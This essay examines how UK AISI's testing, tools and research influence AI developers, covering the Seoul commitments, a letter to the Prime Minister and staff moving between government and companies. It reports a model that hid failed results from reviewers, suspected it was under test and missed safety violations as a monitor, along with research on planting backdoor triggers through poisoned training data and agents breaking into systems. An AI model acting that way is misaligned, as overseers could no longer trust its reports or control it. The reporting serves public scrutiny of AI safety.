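If a peer's account in the House of Lords is correct, Anthropic released Fable 5 despite weaknesses that UK AISI had already found. Hansard contains nothing about a fix or a second test. Anthropic may have fixed the worst weaknesses privately, or judged the remaining ones acceptable.

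Evidence that these programmes delay releases is even weaker. The biggest changes to launches in 2026 came after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models and the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Those cases show that developers respond to official pressure, but they are poor evidence that a voluntary test with no threat behind it would lead a company to delay a release.

### Who uses the institutes' tools and research

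Inspect, the free testing software that UK AISI released in May 2024, has spread more visibly than the institute's confidential findings. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks, chooses what tools the model may use and sets a rule for scoring its answers. Inspect then runs the tasks and records each step, so another tester can check what happened or repeat the test on a different model.

METR, an American non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, is one of the independent testers that adopted Inspect. It had built its own software for this purpose but switched to the British tool. Since its own software worked, METR probably thinks Inspect is better, or at least easier to maintain.

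The use of Inspect is easier to attribute to the institute than a safer model would be, because the institute wrote it. But without Inspect, testers would have used other software, so it mainly saves them time and makes their results easier to compare. Its effect on developers is also indirect, since a company could run all its tests in Inspect and still release a model that failed them.

Research takes longer to reach a product. Even the shortest projects in the Alignment Project's first round could hardly have finished before the autumn of 2026, so it is too early to expect developers to use the results.

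The institute's older research gives a better idea of what to look for. In October 2025 its staff, working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reported that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a language model. The number of documents needed hardly changed between models with 600 million parameters (the adjustable values that store what a model has learned) and models with 13 billion. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be far harder for a large model. A developer that took the result seriously would search its data for small clusters of suspicious documents. Anthropic knew about the result because it helped run the experiment, but the study doesn't show that any company changed its checks.

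Government research can easily get too much credit for what developers do. In August 2025 the institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a study in which they removed texts about biological threats from a model's training data. This made it much harder to get the model to give dangerous advice later, even by downloading it and training it further. That same month OpenAI released an open-weight model and said it had filtered its training data for similar material. But OpenAI had reused filters from its older GPT-4o model, so it had adopted the practice before the study appeared. The study was still useful because it showed other developers how such filtering works and how well it resists tampering.

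### Did companies keep their Seoul promises?

Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, including a promise to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would explain which risks it considered intolerable, how it would recognise them and what it would do if it could not keep a model's risks below the intolerable level. Four more companies joined later.

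By March 2025, METR had counted 12 companies with published frameworks, or

12 / 20 = 60%

of those that had signed. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was among the signatories that METR did not list.

The publication dates are better evidence of the promise's effect than the total number of frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before the Seoul summit opened, so the promise can't explain those three. The other nine came afterwards, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days around the Paris deadline. Three large companies are unlikely to have finished such documents in the same fortnight by chance. The deadline seems to have made at least some of them write down a policy or publish one sooner.

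Following a framework is harder than publishing one. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model 22 days later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was fulfilling its public commitments. The dispute was possible partly because the Seoul commitments included transparency but set no deadline for publishing.

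*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a more systematic study of earlier promises, which companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. It scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed in public. The average score was about half of the maximum, although OpenAI reached 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would also score zero, so the scores measure openness better than safety. However, outsiders have little other evidence for judging whether a company has kept a voluntary promise.

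Campaigners conclude that companies' promises need to be backed by law. ControlAI, a British campaign group, points out that the companies' commitments are still voluntary, although Peter Kyle said Labour would work to make them mandatory. Ritchie recalls that Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. In the United States, ARI (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September, after a summer of incidents with AI agents. They welcomed companies' progress on transparency but said that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for compulsory, independent audits. The nine frameworks published after Seoul suggest, however, that a voluntary commitment with a deadline can have some effect before a law exists.

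### The letter of 29 November

A laboratory can also change what developers do by persuading ministers to act. UK AISI has unusually direct access to them. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Parliament's researchers also use its work. The House of Lords Library quoted its finding that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control were improving.

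On Sunday 29 November, the institute sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter signed by its directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). He used it the next day before a committee of senior MPs. The directors' main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. They wrote that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months" (quoted in The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

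*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest press account of the letter. The directors wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always does what its developers intend. Some of their evidence came from the developers. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI had valued the computing its research agents used in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding company shares.

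The institute had also measured how quickly models were improving at hacking. The length of the cyber tasks that they could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and by February it was doubling in under five, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Over a year, those rates multiply the length of the tasks by

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 and 2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3

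so the difference soon becomes large. The strongest models released since February were improving even faster.

Its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra gave another reason to doubt that AI can supervise other AI. Faisal reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers and suspected in 85% of runs that someone was testing it. When the model reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. Perhaps excuses in the reasoning led the model to overlook violations.

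The directors concluded that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but added that they "remain highly uncertain". Burnham read both the conclusion and the caveat to the MPs, although politicians often leave out such uncertainty.

### What the letter changed

Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Prime Minister's Office also asked AI companies to work with the institute on the standards it is due to publish before the G20 meeting in Miami, which Faisal says is on 14 and 15 December. That gives the institute about two weeks to turn its warning into proposals that other governments can discuss.

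Burnham had said more than two months before the letter that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a global agreement, so the letter did not give him the idea (*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, Stanciuc, 22 September 2026). He had other reasons to speak at the end of November. An apparently AI-assisted cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and he had talked to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday. The letter was dated Sunday, for a hearing on Monday, and the institute seems to have written it for the occasion.

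It probably affected the emphasis. Burnham put recursive self-improvement at the centre of his statement and relied on the institute's judgement on it, which is more persuasive than a politician's own opinion. He also acknowledged that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027.

British law has not changed so far. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation in September, and the government's reply on 20 November emphasised the role of existing regulators. Ten days later, after receiving the institute's letter, Burnham still thought that common international principles should come before a British AI bill. There is no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The letter is less than a week old, though, and governments rarely change a law that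 quickly.

### Where the influence stops

Developers can still bypass the laboratories, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 in September. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Prime Minister Burnham about it in the House of Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The hostile question was embarrassing for a company that presents itself as careful, but Anthropic had broken no rule.

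The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026. It wants to develop good practice with the companies, which could later inform formal standards. This is a reasonable position for a body that depends on the companies' consent, and ministers, not the institute, would have to propose any law.

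But the same document weakens the government's defence of the present system. The institute wrote that progress had outpaced several of companies' risk management practices, and that risks were now appearing earlier, during model development. When an MP suggested in the Commons that voluntary commitments were insufficient, the minister replied that existing regulations apply to AI "at the point of use" and that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government new powers over chatbots (Hansard). Neither the regulations nor the new powers would help much with an agent that escapes from a developer's computers before it is sold.

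### People who change sides

The institutes need people who have worked at AI companies, and some of their staff and allies later join those companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, soon after leaving the government. Leung worked on governance at OpenAI before she joined UK AISI. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, now leads the philanthropically funded Resolution.

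Politicians and advisers have moved too. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute, became a senior adviser to Anthropic. According to the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the official committee that reviewed the appointment agreed that he had made numerous decisions affecting the AI industry as prime minister. A parliamentary letter to the government expressed concern about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, who had taken a global lobbying job (UK Parliament). Clifford also chaired ARIA, one of the public bodies that fund the Alignment Project.

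A tester who joins a developer may bring good habits and know whom to call when a model fails a test. The risk is that testers who hope to work for a company may soften their reports on its model before they leave. None of these moves shows that anyone did so, but outsiders would have trouble noticing because the institutes keep many results confidential. Waiting periods before staff join a company they have tested would reduce the risk, but would also make it harder to recruit people who have already given up much higher salaries.

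### Parliament's difficulty in getting a meeting

When Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, he promised to keep both Houses of Parliament informed about its work. MPs have sometimes had difficulty getting that information. In July 2026 the Commons business committee asked to meet the institute for its inquiry into AI, business and the future of work. The institute did not offer a date until early September, and the date it proposed was during the party conference break, when the committee's members would be away.

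The chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Henry de Zoete on 7 September to complain. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, said this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He asked for a reply by 15 September and for a meeting in a week when Parliament was sitting. In the week he complained, the press reported Anthropic's decision to bypass the institute, which may have distracted its staff, but the committee had already been waiting for almost two months.

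A slow reply to a committee matters because MPs can't read most of the institute's test results, and questioning the people who ran the tests is one of the few ways they have to judge whether developers act on the results. The parliamentary letter about Clifford also contained questions for the government about what incidents developers had to report and whether their voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. MPs could judge those commitments much better if the institute told them, even in private, how many of the flaws it reported remained when it checked again.
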